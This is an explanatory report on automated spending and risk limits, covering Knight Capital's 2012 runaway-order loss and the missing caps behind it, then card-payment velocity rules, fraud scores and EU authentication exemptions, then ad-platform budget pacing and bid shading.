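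Before orders reached SMARS, Knight checked them for errors when customers sent them, in its order management system, and in the system that filled some orders internally. All 212 orders were genuine, so these checks had no errors to find. The error arose afterwards, inside SMARS, which had too few checks on the orders it sent out.

SMARS had a price check that kept it from buying at more than 9.5% above the lowest offer, or selling at more than 9.5% below the highest bid, at the time the parent order arrived. If a stock was on offer at $20, SMARS could pay up to $21.90, so Power Peg could buy it at $20.05 any number of times. The check also exempted orders that arrived before the open for the exchange's opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even without that exemption, the check would have helped only in the stocks whose prices moved furthest.

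The unwanted shares went into the *33 Account*, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts purchases and short sales together, but nothing happened automatically when the account passed it. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count orders that had not yet traded.

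Knight monitored its positions mainly with a tool called PMON, which showed trades only after they had happened. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the 33 Account at the open. But PMON could not block orders, sent no alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know the $2 million limit to see that the account had exceeded it. PMON's figures were also late and inaccurate during heavy trading.

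One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic stop that shut down some of its strategies when they lost more than a set amount. Knight therefore knew how to build such a stop but had not put one on SMARS. A loss limit on SMARS might still have reacted slowly, because while a program is pushing up the price of a stock it is buying, its earlier purchases gain value on paper, and the loss appears only when the price falls back.

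The last safeguard would have been to disconnect SMARS. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and left the problem to technology staff who were trying to repair the software while it traded. Fox Business' *Did Weak Controls Contribute to Knight's Trading Loss?* cites an unnamed source who said no single person at Knight was in charge of the response. The same source said the exchange could have cut off all of Knight's orders, but this would also have stopped many legitimate ones. That was a serious drawback for a firm that handled a tenth of the market, though it would have been less serious if Knight had been able to disconnect only SMARS, which handled about 1% of trading.

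The delay led to calls for exchanges to have their own kill switches. Nearly all the participants at an SEC meeting in October 2012 supported the idea, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). An exchange would automatically halt a broker once its trading volume passed a preset threshold, according to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better than a complicated one. The panelists agreed that simplicity mattered but wanted several thresholds and time for a firm to explain itself before the exchange halted its trading, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*.

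When a program trades as fast as Knight's did, taking time to explain what is happening is expensive. A limit on total volume would also have had to allow for Knight's normal business, so it might have triggered late. A limit on the firm's share of trading in each stock would probably have triggered sooner, since Knight accounted for more than half the trading in dozens of them.

### What a connected limit would have done

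Knight's position grew by $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. The average rate *r* was therefore about $2.46 million a second. If a limit allows the position to grow by an amount *C* before it blocks further orders, the time until it does so is

$$t = \frac{C}{r}.$$

At that rate, the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have stopped the orders in about 0.8 seconds, and a $100 million cap would have stopped them in about 41 seconds. If the loss were again 6.9% of the position, it would have been about $7 million under the $100 million cap. The actual loss would probably have been lower, because a smaller position is easier to sell without moving prices.

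This calculation assumes that the position grew steadily, but it probably did not, because removing the new code spread the fault to seven more servers partway through. If the position grew at a quarter of the average rate in the first few minutes, the $100 million cap would have taken nearly three minutes to act. The loss would have been about the same, because the cap would still have acted at $100 million.

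The calculation also assumes that the system counts each order as soon as it goes out, but Knight's monitoring tool ran late that morning. A five-minute delay at the average rate adds about $740 million by the overshoot rule, so the $100 million cap would have stopped the orders at about $840 million, with a loss of about $58 million.

A firm-wide cap of $2 million or $100 million would have stopped Knight from doing business, because a market maker has to own shares to sell to customers. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) for the second quarter, Knight ordinarily held billions of dollars of securities, mainly shares. On 30 June 2012 it owned $2.10 billion and had sold another $1.67 billion short, a gross position of $3.77 billion. A $100 million cap makes sense only as a limit on how far the position can grow beyond normal, or on a single program or account.

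A reasonable firm-wide cap on gross positions might have been $5 billion. Starting from its June position, Knight would have been $1.23 billion below that cap, and Power Peg would have reached it in a little over eight minutes.

The choice between a gross and a net cap matters even more. A net cap subtracts short sales from purchases, because losses on one offset gains on the other when the whole market moves. Knight's mistaken purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only $350 million. With the June net position of $430 million, the total is $780 million, so a $1 billion net cap would probably never have triggered.

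| Limit connected to SMARS | Room for mistaken orders | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million on the 33 Account | $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million above the normal position | $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $5 billion gross, whole firm | $1.23 billion | 8 minutes | $85 million |
| $1 billion net, whole firm | $570 million net | Probably never | $458 million |

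Knight's published measure of its risk had the same weakness. The company estimated that a 10% fall in prices at the end of June would have cost it $41.9 million, because gains on the short sales would have offset most of the losses. The same test on the mistaken positions gives a loss of $35 million, about a thirteenth of what Knight lost. The test assumes that all prices move together, but Knight had pushed up the prices of the shares it bought and driven down those it sold.

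The best check would have been one the SEC suggested, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, which needs no dollar threshold. If a customer asks for 300 shares and SMARS has already bought 300, the check refuses the next child order. Power Peg's own counter used to do this, but a separate check would have kept working after Knight moved the counter. It would have covered only this kind of fault, though. If a customer's system had mistakenly sent 10,000 genuine orders, each would have matched its own child orders, and Knight would have needed a cap on the total.

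### A failed release or missing limits

Many accounts treat Knight's loss as a failure to release software properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws four remedies from it: checking a new version on every server, deleting unused code, acting on alerts, and automatic rollback (returning to the previous version when something goes wrong). None of these limits how much money a program can spend. Automatic rollback is an odd choice because Knight's own rollback spread the fault. An automatic one would have spread it sooner, unless it also stopped orders that carried the reused flag.

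*Software is infrastructure* (2025) also attributes the loss to Knight's engineering, including its failure to remove the old code and to test the new version properly. But its list of causes includes two missing limits on what faulty software can do, a kill switch and a safeguard against a runaway trading loop.

The SEC said that a written procedure for double-checking the release could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event, and that acting on the e-mails or retesting Power Peg in 2005 could also have prevented it. It also found that Knight broke the rule by having no automatic firm-wide limit and too few checks on what SMARS sent out. It said the weak checks in SMARS made the effects of the other mistakes worse.

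The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the findings about testing old code and reviewing releases resemble Regulation SCI, a separate rule on the reliability of market systems. The SEC had only proposed that rule at the time, and it would not have applied to brokers in general. A broker that read the market access rule as a list of limits could have been surprised that it also covered how technicians copy files.

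The release mistake made SMARS malfunction, but the loss reached $460 million because limits were missing. The limits deserve more weight than the release mistake, because a firm can check only for the mistakes it thinks of, while a cap works whatever the cause. But a cap is also software, and a release mistake can break it too. Power Peg's counter was a sound limit until Knight moved it without testing the result, so a firm also has to test its limits after every change, including limits in code it believes it no longer uses.

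### The warning in October 2011

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through a different fault. It used test data to practice disaster recovery one weekend in October 2011, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data to produce quotes.

Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to the disaster-recovery checklist telling staff to check the test data. The SEC criticized these fixes as too narrow because each was designed to prevent a repeat of the same problem. Knight did not consider whether its controls would catch a mistaken order from another system or with another cause, and it still had no way to detect that a system was using out-of-date data. The fixes did nothing about SMARS, and a check on the July 2012 release would not have prevented the October 2011 loss, but an automatic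 limit on the firm's total position could have contained both losses.

Knight's formal reviews had the same gap. Before the market access rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block orders, and they concluded that Knight complied with the rule. Later reviews missed the same problems, and the reviewers spent much of their time correcting the list of controls. They did not add the desk responsible for the October loss to the list until July 2012.

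In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error, it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, though it accepted that he had not noticed the error. Correct wording would not have helped, because eight senior employees had assured him that the firm complied and he believed them.

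### The penalty, the rescue and the merger

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss. The SEC also censured the firm and found that it had broken the rules on short selling, because SMARS had sold shares short without marking the orders as short sales or first arranging to borrow the shares. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, order routers and incident response, and to examine whether its firm-wide limits could block orders automatically. Knight agreed to carry out the consultant's recommendations, or alternatives that the consultant accepted.

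By then the loss had already ended Knight's independence. With $1.5 billion of equity (assets minus debts) at the end of June 2012, the company should have been able to survive a $458 million loss, but it had only $365 million in cash. Customers sent it fewer orders, its trading partners lost confidence, and the company warned of "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue in business.

On 6 August, three trading days after the fault, a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, below that day's market price. Converting all the preferred shares would give the group about 73% of the company. It included the investment firms Jefferies and Blackstone and the trading firm GETCO, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Knight Capital Group Gets Friendly Capital Infusion*.

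Knight said at the time that its brokerage subsidiaries had always held the capital regulators required. The SEC later said the event caused "significant net capital problems". Both statements can be true if the brokerage came close to the minimum without falling below it. On 1 July 2013 Knight merged with GETCO to form KCG Holdings.

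## Velocity checks and fraud scores in card payments

A limit on the size of Knight's position would have contained its loss, whatever caused the faulty orders. A card issuer, the bank or firm that provides the card, cannot rely on size limits alone, because a thief with stolen card details may spend €40 at an ordinary shop, just as the customer would. Issuers therefore combine fixed spending limits with velocity checks and with *fraud scores*, which estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent.

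### One purchase from shop to bank and back

When a customer orders a €180 pair of boots from an online shop, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its *acquirer*, the bank or payment firm that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the card's issuer. The issuer approves or declines, and its answer returns by the same route. This exchange, called *authorization*, usually takes a few seconds at most. The money moves later, when the shop submits the final amount.

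Several parties check the payment along the way:

| Stage | Who checks | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Shop | Attempts per card, device or internet address |
| Proof of identity, if required | Issuer | Code or fingerprint from the customer |
| Request in transit | Acquirer and network | Signs of fraud across many shops and cards |
| Decision | Issuer | Stolen-card list, available credit, spending limits, velocity rules, fraud score |
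| No answer from the issuer | Network | Limits that the issuer set in advance |
| After the purchase | Network | Share of the shop's payments that led to fraud reports or disputes |

In Europe the proof of identity is called *strong authentication*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) defines it as at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN, something she has, such as her phone, and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works once, for one amount and one payee. If the shop changes the price to €190, the code becomes invalid. The check needs no threshold because the amount must match exactly.

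When the issuer approves the €180 payment for the boots, it immediately takes that amount off the customer's available credit, although the shop has not yet been paid. If she had €1,000 available before, she can now spend €820. Trading limits that count open orders work in a similar way.

### Counting attempts

A velocity rule has five parts: a key, a counter, a time window, a threshold and an action. In the rule "decline a card after more than five attempts in an hour", the key is the card number, the counter adds up attempts, the window is an hour, the threshold is five and the action is to decline. For each new attempt at time *t*, the program finds

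$$N_k(t) = \text{attempts with key } k \text{ in the window of length } w \text{ ending at } t$$

and acts if the number is above the threshold. A rule about money adds up amounts instead.

The simplest window is fixed, with the counter starting at zero at 10:00 and again at 11:00. A thief who makes five attempts at 10:58 and five more at 11:01 stays within the rule, although he has made ten attempts in three minutes. A sliding window always covers the past 60 minutes, so it blocks the second group, but the program must store the time of each recent attempt for every card.

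A common compromise keeps two fixed counters and assumes that the previous hour's attempts were evenly spread. At 11:01, 59 minutes of the past hour fall before 11:00, so the program counts 59/60 of the five earlier attempts, or about 4.9. One more attempt brings the total to 5.9, so the program declines it. But if all five attempts came at 10:05, the true count at 11:10 is zero. The program still counts 50/60 of them, or about 4.2, and wrongly declines the next purchase.

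The choice of key matters more than the type of window. In *card testing*, criminals try many stolen or guessed card numbers on small purchases to find out which ones work. Suppose an attacker tests 600 numbers an hour on a charity's donation page, using 200 internet addresses, and 95% of the numbers fail. The page has three sliding-window rules:

| Key | Threshold in an hour | Attack's count | Result |
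|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 5 attempts | 1 per card | No alarm |
| Internet address | 5 attempts | 3 per address | No alarm |
| Whole page | 30 declined payments | 570 | Alarm after about three minutes |

By the time the alarm goes off, the attacker has tested about 33 cards and found one or two that work. Without the third rule, he would find 30 working cards an hour. But if the rule shuts the page, anyone can stop the charity's donations by submitting bad card numbers. Requiring strong authentication from everyone for the next hour is better because it stops most tests and lets donors continue.

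European law also sets some velocity limits directly. After at most five consecutive failed authentication attempts, the provider must block the customer's access or payments, at least temporarily. Five random guesses at a four-digit PIN have a one in 2,000 chance of success. That protects each customer well, but a gang with 2,000 stolen cards could expect to guess one PIN, and more if people choose predictable PINs. Software such as budgeting apps may fetch account data at most four times in 24 hours without a request from the customer, unless the bank and the customer agree to more.

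### Scores and cut-offs

A velocity rule uses one or two facts about a payment, while a fraud score combines many. The provider fits a statistical model to past payments, some of them fraudulent, and uses it to score each new payment. Velocity counts can be among the model's inputs. A provider that wants to skip strong authentication because a payment is low-risk must consider at least the customer's spending pattern, the payment history of all its customers, any signs that the payment is unusual for this customer and, if the provider supplied the device or software, the locations of the payer and the payee.

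Cut-offs turn the score into a decision. An issuer might decline payments with an estimated fraud risk above 20%, ask for authentication when the risk is between 0.5% and 20%, and approve the rest. The middle band is a soft limit, but it depends less on anyone's attention than Citigroup's pop-up did, because a thief still needs the customer's phone or fingerprint to continue.

Rules usually run alongside the score and can override it. If the customer has reported the card stolen, the issuer declines the payment even at a fraud score of 0.1%. Staff can also write a rule within an hour of spotting a new attack, whereas the model may need weeks to learn it, because many customers report fraud only after reading their statements. But rules accumulate, and although each looks harmless, ten rules that each decline 0.2% of good payments can together decline up to 2%.

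### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and a rule catches 80% of frauds but also flags 1% of good payments. Among a million payments there are 1,000 frauds, and the rule stops 800 of them. It also stops 9,990 of the 999,000 good payments. Only about 7% of its alarms are right. In general, if *f* is the fraud rate, *c* the share of frauds caught and *a* the share of good payments flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

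$$\frac{cf}{cf + a(1-f)}.$$

Catching more fraud barely raises the share of alarms that are right. If a rule caught every fraud but flagged 1% of good payments, only 9% of its alarms would be right, because the good payments it flagged would still outnumber the frauds. For half the alarms to be right, the rule has to flag about 0.08% of good payments instead of 1%.

Real fraud rates are lower than one in a thousand. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In 2024, 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person. The same rule would perform as follows on a million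 payments of each kind:

| Payments | Frauds | Frauds stopped | Good payments stopped | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Remote, 2024 | 680 | 544 | 9,993 | 5.2% |
| In person, 2024 | 30 | 24 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The last two rows are too pessimistic, because the measured fraud rates include only fraud that got past the checks. If issuers already stop four out of five fraudulent remote payments, there are about 3,400 fraud attempts per million payments, and about 21% of the rule's alarms are correct.

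Combining signals helps more. Suppose a second rule also catches 80% of frauds and flags 1% of good payments, and the issuer declines only what both rules flag. If the rules make mistakes independently, the issuer stops 640 of 1,000 frauds and about 100 of a million good payments, so 86% of the declined payments are fraudulent. But the rules' mistakes may not be independent. A customer on holiday may be in a new country, spending more than usual and using a different phone, so several signals can be wrong at once.

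### The cost of refusing good customers

Payment firms call a refused legitimate payment a *false decline*. According to the EBA and ECB, the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, and the average card payment was €36. At those values, the rule in the first example stops €60,800 of fraud and about €360,000 of legitimate purchases.

The two amounts are not equally costly, because a refused customer may pay another way, and if she doesn't, the shop loses only its profit on the sale. With a 20% profit margin, the shops lose about €36,000 if half of the refused customers give up, and €72,000 if all of them do, which is more than the frauds were worth. If the issuer asks for authentication instead and one good customer in ten gives up, the shops lose only about €7,200. The issuer may also lose money later if the customer starts using a different card.

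False declines are much harder to measure than fraud. A customer who finds a fraudulent payment complains and gets a refund, which leaves a record. A refused customer usually pays with something else, and the issuer records only a decline. The issuer can estimate how many of a rule's declines are false by approving a small random sample of the payments it would have declined. In the example, approving 2% of the 10,790 flagged payments would let through about 16 frauds, worth around €1,200.

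### Limits that rise as fraud falls

European law lets a payment provider skip strong authentication for a low-risk remote payment, but the maximum amount depends on the provider's own fraud rate. The rate is the value of its fraudulent remote payments over the past 90 days divided by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, including those with strong authentication. Money that the provider recovers still counts as fraud. For cards, the limits are:

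| Provider's fraud rate, at most | Largest payment without strong authentication |
|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

Suppose a provider handled €200 million of remote card payments in 90 days, of which €110,000 was fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.055%, so it may skip authentication for the €180 boots, while a provider with a rate of 0.1% may not. Even the first provider has to authenticate the customer if its live analysis finds any of six warning signs, such as malware, abnormal spending or an unusual location.

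If fraud at the first provider rises to €130,000, its rate becomes 0.065%. The provider must immediately tell its regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the €250 limit but can keep the €100 one. To regain the higher limit, it must send the regulator evidence that its rate was at or below 0.06% for one quarter.

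Two quarters is slow for a circuit breaker, and a sudden wave of fraud could do most of its damage before the limit falls. But the provider has a reason to act sooner, because according to the EBA and ECB, a provider that skips strong authentication is liable for any unauthorized payment that results. The law also requires a yearly audit of the method and the reported rates, because a provider that undercounts fraud gets a higher limit.

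Providers used this exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments that went through without strong authentication in 2024. In the second half of that year, fraud on these payments was about 0.08% by value, close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments over the whole year. A separate exemption covers remote payments of up to €30 without requiring the provider to score each one. Fraud on those payments was higher, at about 0.11%, which suggests that the risk analysis prevents some fraud. The comparison is rough, since small payments differ in other ways and, according to the report, fraudsters may deliberately target payments that qualify for common exemptions.

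Within the EEA, fraud rates were twice as high for card payments without strong authentication as for those with it. For bank transfers, fraud rates were higher with authentication, but many of the transfers without it went between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. Authentication also does little when a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money, and such cases accounted for over half of the value of transfer fraud.

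### Contactless payments

European rules allow a contactless payment of up to €50 in a shop without a PIN or other strong authentication. The provider must still ask for authentication once the customer has spent €150 or made five contactless payments since last authenticating, and it can choose which of the two to count. Entering the PIN resets the count.

The money limit allows a total above €150 because the regulation compares €150 with the sum of the previous payments, excluding the current one. A thief who finds a card whose count has just been reset can make four payments of €50, for a total of €200. Under the five-payment limit, he could spend €250. The money limit also requires a PIN less often for small purchases. Someone who buys only coffee at €3 a cup would enter her PIN after every five cups under the payment limit, but only after more than fifty under the money limit.

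Britain had the same structure, with limits of £100 for each contactless payment and either £300 in total or five payments in a row. On 19 March 2026 it replaced these limits with a requirement that the provider identify the payment as low risk, under the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). Almost 95% of eligible card payments in British shops were contactless in 2024, according to research by the bank Barclays cited in the FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*.

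The change has had little immediate effect. Most customers still have the old limits, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. A bank that raises its limit has no fixed fraud rate to stay under, but a significant rise in fraud could mean that its payments no longer qualify for the exemption, according to a summary of the FCA's guidance by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). This is more flexible than the European table for online payments, and a bank can raise its limit with inflation without waiting for a change in the law. But the bank and the regulator may disagree about what counts as significant, and the limit doesn't fall automatically while they argue.

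The FCA also encourages banks to let customers set their own contactless limit or turn contactless off. A customer who never spends more than £30 at a time can then have a tighter limit than the bank could impose on everyone. The European Union is likely to require something similar. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, providers will have to offer spending limits and a way to block payments, and those without proper fraud prevention will have to cover customers' losses. The agreed text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions for low-risk and low-value payments, according to Zammit and Savona of the law firm WH Partners. Parliament's final vote is provisionally set for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

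### Visa's limits on shops

A shop can also have too much fraud. Visa merged five monitoring programs into one in April 2025, and each month the new program calculates a ratio for online and other remote payments:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{fraud reports} + \text{disputes}}{\text{settled payments}}.$$

A dispute is a cardholder's challenge to a payment, for example because the goods never arrived. In the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, a shop is over the limit at 1.5%, down from 2.2% before 1 April 2026, according to Visa (2025). The limit applies only to shops with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month, so a small shop with a few bad weeks is not affected.

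Suppose a shop settles 120,000 payments in a month and has 900 fraud reports and 1,000 disputes. Together, the reports and disputes equal 1.58% of its payments, which was within Visa's limit in March 2026 but above it in April. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* explains that after a second breach within 12 months, Visa charges $8 for each further fraud report or dispute. Another month like this one would cost the shop $15,200.

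Acquirers have a lower limit than shops, 0.5% across all their shops, with a stricter category starting at 0.7%. If all of an acquirer's shops had a ratio of 1%, the acquirer would be well over its limit even though no shop was over its own. Acquirers therefore have reason to be stricter with shops than Visa is.

Visa's ratio is based on the number of payments, while the European fraud rate is based on their value. A thousand frauds of €1 each add as much to the European rate as one fraud of €1,000, but a thousand times as much to Visa's ratio. A provider that monitors only the European rate could overlook card testing, which uses small amounts.

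Visa has a separate limit for card testing, which it calls *enumeration*. The thresholds are 300,000 test attempts in a month and 20% of a shop's authorization requests. Declined attempts count too, so a shop can breach the limit even if issuers refuse every test. The shop has to block the tests before it sends them to its acquirer, with a rule like the one on the donation page. An attacker making only seven attempts a minute would pass 300,000 in 30 days.

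### When the issuer does not answer

Visa and Mastercard offer *stand-in processing*, in which the network approves or declines payments for an issuer whose computers have failed or are taking too long to reply. This lets customers keep buying things like food and petrol, within limits that the issuer set in advance. When the issuer's systems recover, the network sends a record of the payments it approved, and the issuer has to honor them.

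Suppose a bank normally lets each customer spend €1,000 a day and sets stand-in limits of €100 per purchase and €200 a day. A customer has already spent €950 when the card network loses contact with her bank's computers. If the network's count starts at zero, she can spend another €200 and finish the day at €1,150. She can exceed her normal limit because the two counters do not share information, but by no more than the €200 the bank chose.

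The €200 limit on each card also caps the bank's total exposure. If customers use 40,000 cards during the outage, they can spend at most €8 million. If each card is used for one purchase at the average of €36, the total is €1.44 million. At the 2024 fraud rate for all card payments, 0.033% by value, about €475 of that would be fraud, so declining all 40,000 purchases to prevent it would make little sense. But thieves may hear about the outage and exploit it. With 500 stolen cards they could take at most €100,000, whereas without the limit they could spend up to each card's available credit.

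Card payment systems also need a rule for when to treat the issuer as unreachable. A long wait holds up customers at the till, while a short one means that more payments are checked against a few simple limits instead of the issuer's full set of checks. European rules set an explicit test for the related case of connections that let other firms reach a customer's bank account. Those firms may presume that a connection has failed when five consecutive requests are not answered within 30 seconds. Until the bank repairs it, they can use the bank's ordinary online banking system for customers, but they must still identify themselves to the bank.

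## Budget pacing, bid caps and overspending in online advertising

An advertiser usually wants to spend its whole budget, because each ad should bring in more than it costs, whereas a card issuer doesn't need its customers to reach their daily limits. But a program that buys every ad it can afford from midnight may use up the budget before breakfast and miss the customers who shop in the evening. Advertising platforms therefore combine spending limits with pacing.

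### From a budget to thousands of bids

Suppose an online shop sells coffee grinders and advertises on Google with a budget of $50 a day. It earns $40 on each grinder before advertising costs, and one in 20 people who click its ad buys one, so a click is worth $2 on average.

Each time someone runs a search or opens a page with ad space, the platform holds an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Its software estimates what showing a shop's ad to that person is worth, then bids against other advertisers. If clicks cost about $1 each, a daily budget of $50 buys about 50 of them. If 2% of the people who see the ad click on it, the shop has to win 2,500 auctions a day to spend that budget. If it wins one auction in four, the software has to bid in 10,000.

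The shop controls these bids only through limits set in advance. A *bid cap* is the most the software may bid in one auction. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines a *cost cap* as a limit on the average cost of a result, such as a sale. A daily budget limits spending across all the day's auctions, and a campaign total limits spending over the whole campaign.

| Limit | Shop's setting | What it allows | What it leaves open |
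|---|---|---|---|
| Bid cap | $1.50 a click | Any bid up to $1.50 | Number of clicks, cost of each sale |
| Cost cap | $25 a sale | One sale at $35 if another costs $15 | Number of sales |
| Daily budget | $50 | Uneven days that average $50 | Cost of each sale |
| Campaign total | $700 for two weeks | Any split over the 14 days | Cost of each sale |

A bid cap can be a hard limit, because the software can check each bid before sending it. A cost cap cannot be as strict, because the platform learns only later whether a click led to a sale, so it has to forecast sales and correct its bids as results come in. If the shop's ad starts attracting people who are just browsing, and only one click in 100 leads to a sale, a bid cap of $1.50 still allows a cost of $150 a sale. With a cost cap of $25, the software should cut its bids until clicks cost about 25 cents, but it can do this only after enough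 clicks have failed to produce sales.

### What a daily budget allows

On the large platforms, a daily budget is an average. According to Google's *About spending limits*, the advertiser in most campaigns pays at most twice the average daily budget on any day and at most 30.4 times that budget in a month, 30.4 being the average number of days in a month. An advertiser with a $50 daily budget can therefore pay up to $100 in a day and $1,520 in a month. Campaigns in which the advertiser pays per sale or other result, instead of per click, have no daily limit.

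Meta can spend up to 75% more than an advertiser's daily budget on a given day, and up to seven times the daily budget in a week. The daily allowance used to be 25%, according to *Increased Budget Flexibility*, a blog post by the advertising consultant Jon Loomer. For ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI can spend up to twice the daily budget in a day and seven times the daily budget from Sunday to Saturday, according to its *Daily budgets*.

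| Platform, with a $50 daily budget | Most in one day | Most over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | $100 | $1,520 a month |
| Meta | $87.50 | $350 a week |
| ChatGPT | $100 | $350 a week |

If twice as many people search for coffee grinders on a Saturday as on a Tuesday, this flexibility helps the shop by moving money from Tuesday to Saturday. But advertisers cannot opt out of it, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*. A shop that can't afford more than $50 on any day has to set its budget to $25, which also halves its monthly limit to $760.

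Google's monthly limit resets on the first of the month, so, as with any fixed window, heavy spending on either side of the reset counts toward two separate limits. Suppose hardly anyone searches for grinders in early April, but demand is strong from 16 April to 15 May. The shop can spend $100 on each of those 30 days, or $3,000 in total, without passing either month's limit.

Cutting the daily budget partway through the month can let a campaign spend more. By Google's formula, the new monthly limit is the amount already spent plus the new daily budget times the days remaining. Suppose the shop has spent $1,500 by the 15th of a 30-day month and has $20 left before the campaign stops. If the owner cuts the daily budget to $40, the limit becomes $1,500 + 15 × $40 = $2,100, and the campaign can spend another $600. On ChatGPT, the limit for the day depends on the highest budget that was active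 at any point that day, so a cut at noon doesn't reduce what the campaign can spend by midnight. On either platform, an owner who wants to stop spending should pause the campaign.

The platform can also change how it interprets a budget when the advertiser has changed nothing. Until June 2026, Google aimed to spend $2,000 a month on a campaign with a $100 daily budget that ran on only 20 days of the month. It now aims for the full monthly limit of $3,040, which is 52% more. An advertiser who still wants to spend $2,000 has to reduce the daily budget to about $66. If a campaign runs on 15 days or fewer, the daily limit of twice the budget keeps it from reaching the monthly limit. With a $100 budget and ten active days, it can spend at most $2,000.

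Meta advertisers can divide a campaign into *ad sets*, groups of ads with their own budgets. If they turn on budget sharing, Meta can move up to 20% of one ad set's budget to another. An ad set with a $10 daily budget can receive another $2. The 75% allowance then applies to the $12 total, so the ad set can spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week.

An advertiser with a fixed sum can set a total budget for the campaign instead of a daily one. Google's total budgets have no daily limit, run for 3 to 90 days for most campaign types, and never cost the advertiser more than the total, according to Google's *About campaign total budgets*. The shop knows the most the campaign can cost but not when the money will be spent. If the grinders sold out on the second day, a daily budget would have left more of the money unspent.

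### Two ways to slow spending

If the shop's software bid the full value of a click in every auction, it might spend $200 a day, four times its budget. One way to slow spending is to skip auctions at random. The software enters each auction with a probability of 25%, and if spending is ahead of plan at noon, it lowers the probability for the afternoon.

The other way is to enter every auction but lower all the bids by the same proportion. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, study a family of such methods for advertisers who do not know their future opportunities or their competitors' budgets. If *v* is the value of a click and *m* is a number that measures how tight the budget is, the bid is

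$$b = \frac{v}{1+m}.$$

With *m* at zero the software bids the full value, and it bids less as *m* rises. After each auction it compares what it spent, *z*, with a target *g*, which is the budget divided by the expected number of auctions, and adjusts *m* by a step size *s*:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; m + s\,(z - g)\big).$$

Suppose each auction sells one click and the shop expects 50 auctions, so its target is $1.00 per auction. With a click worth $2 and *m* at 0.25, it bids $1.60. In many ad auctions the winner pays the next-highest bid, and the shop wins and pays $1.20. That is 20 cents over the target, so with a step size of 0.1, *m* rises by 0.02 to 0.27 and the next bid is about $1.57. If the shop loses that auction, it spends nothing, *m* falls by 0.1 to 0.17, and the next bid is about $1.71. Over many auctions, *m* settles where average spending, including the auctions the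 shop loses, is close to $1.00. A bigger step reacts faster to a busy hour but makes the bids vary more.

Lowering bids usually buys more clicks for the same money than skipping auctions. Suppose a shop has a budget of $250 for 1,000 auctions, each for a click worth $2, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2. If the shop bids the full $2, it wins every auction it enters at an average price of $1, so it has to skip three quarters of them and gets 250 clicks. If it bids $1 in every auction instead, it wins the cheaper half at an average of 50 cents and gets 500 clicks.

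The advantage of lowering bids over skipping auctions at random depends on accurate estimates of what each click is worth. If the expensive clicks come from the people most likely to buy, and the shop's software values all clicks equally, lower bids will leave it with the people least likely to buy. Skipping auctions at random gives it a fair sample of everyone.

Meta's documentation describes pacing as an adjustment to the bid, which suggests the second method. If an advertiser chooses "accelerated delivery", Meta turns this adjustment off and enters the ads in every eligible auction at the full maximum bid, so the budget may run out before the end of the day.

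Platforms run this kind of software for thousands of advertisers at once, and each one's bids change the prices that the others pay. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that when all the bidders use a natural version of the multiplier method, the total value of the ads to the advertisers who win them is at least half of the best possible total, counting no advertiser for more than it could pay. This is a worst-case guarantee, so typical results may be much better.

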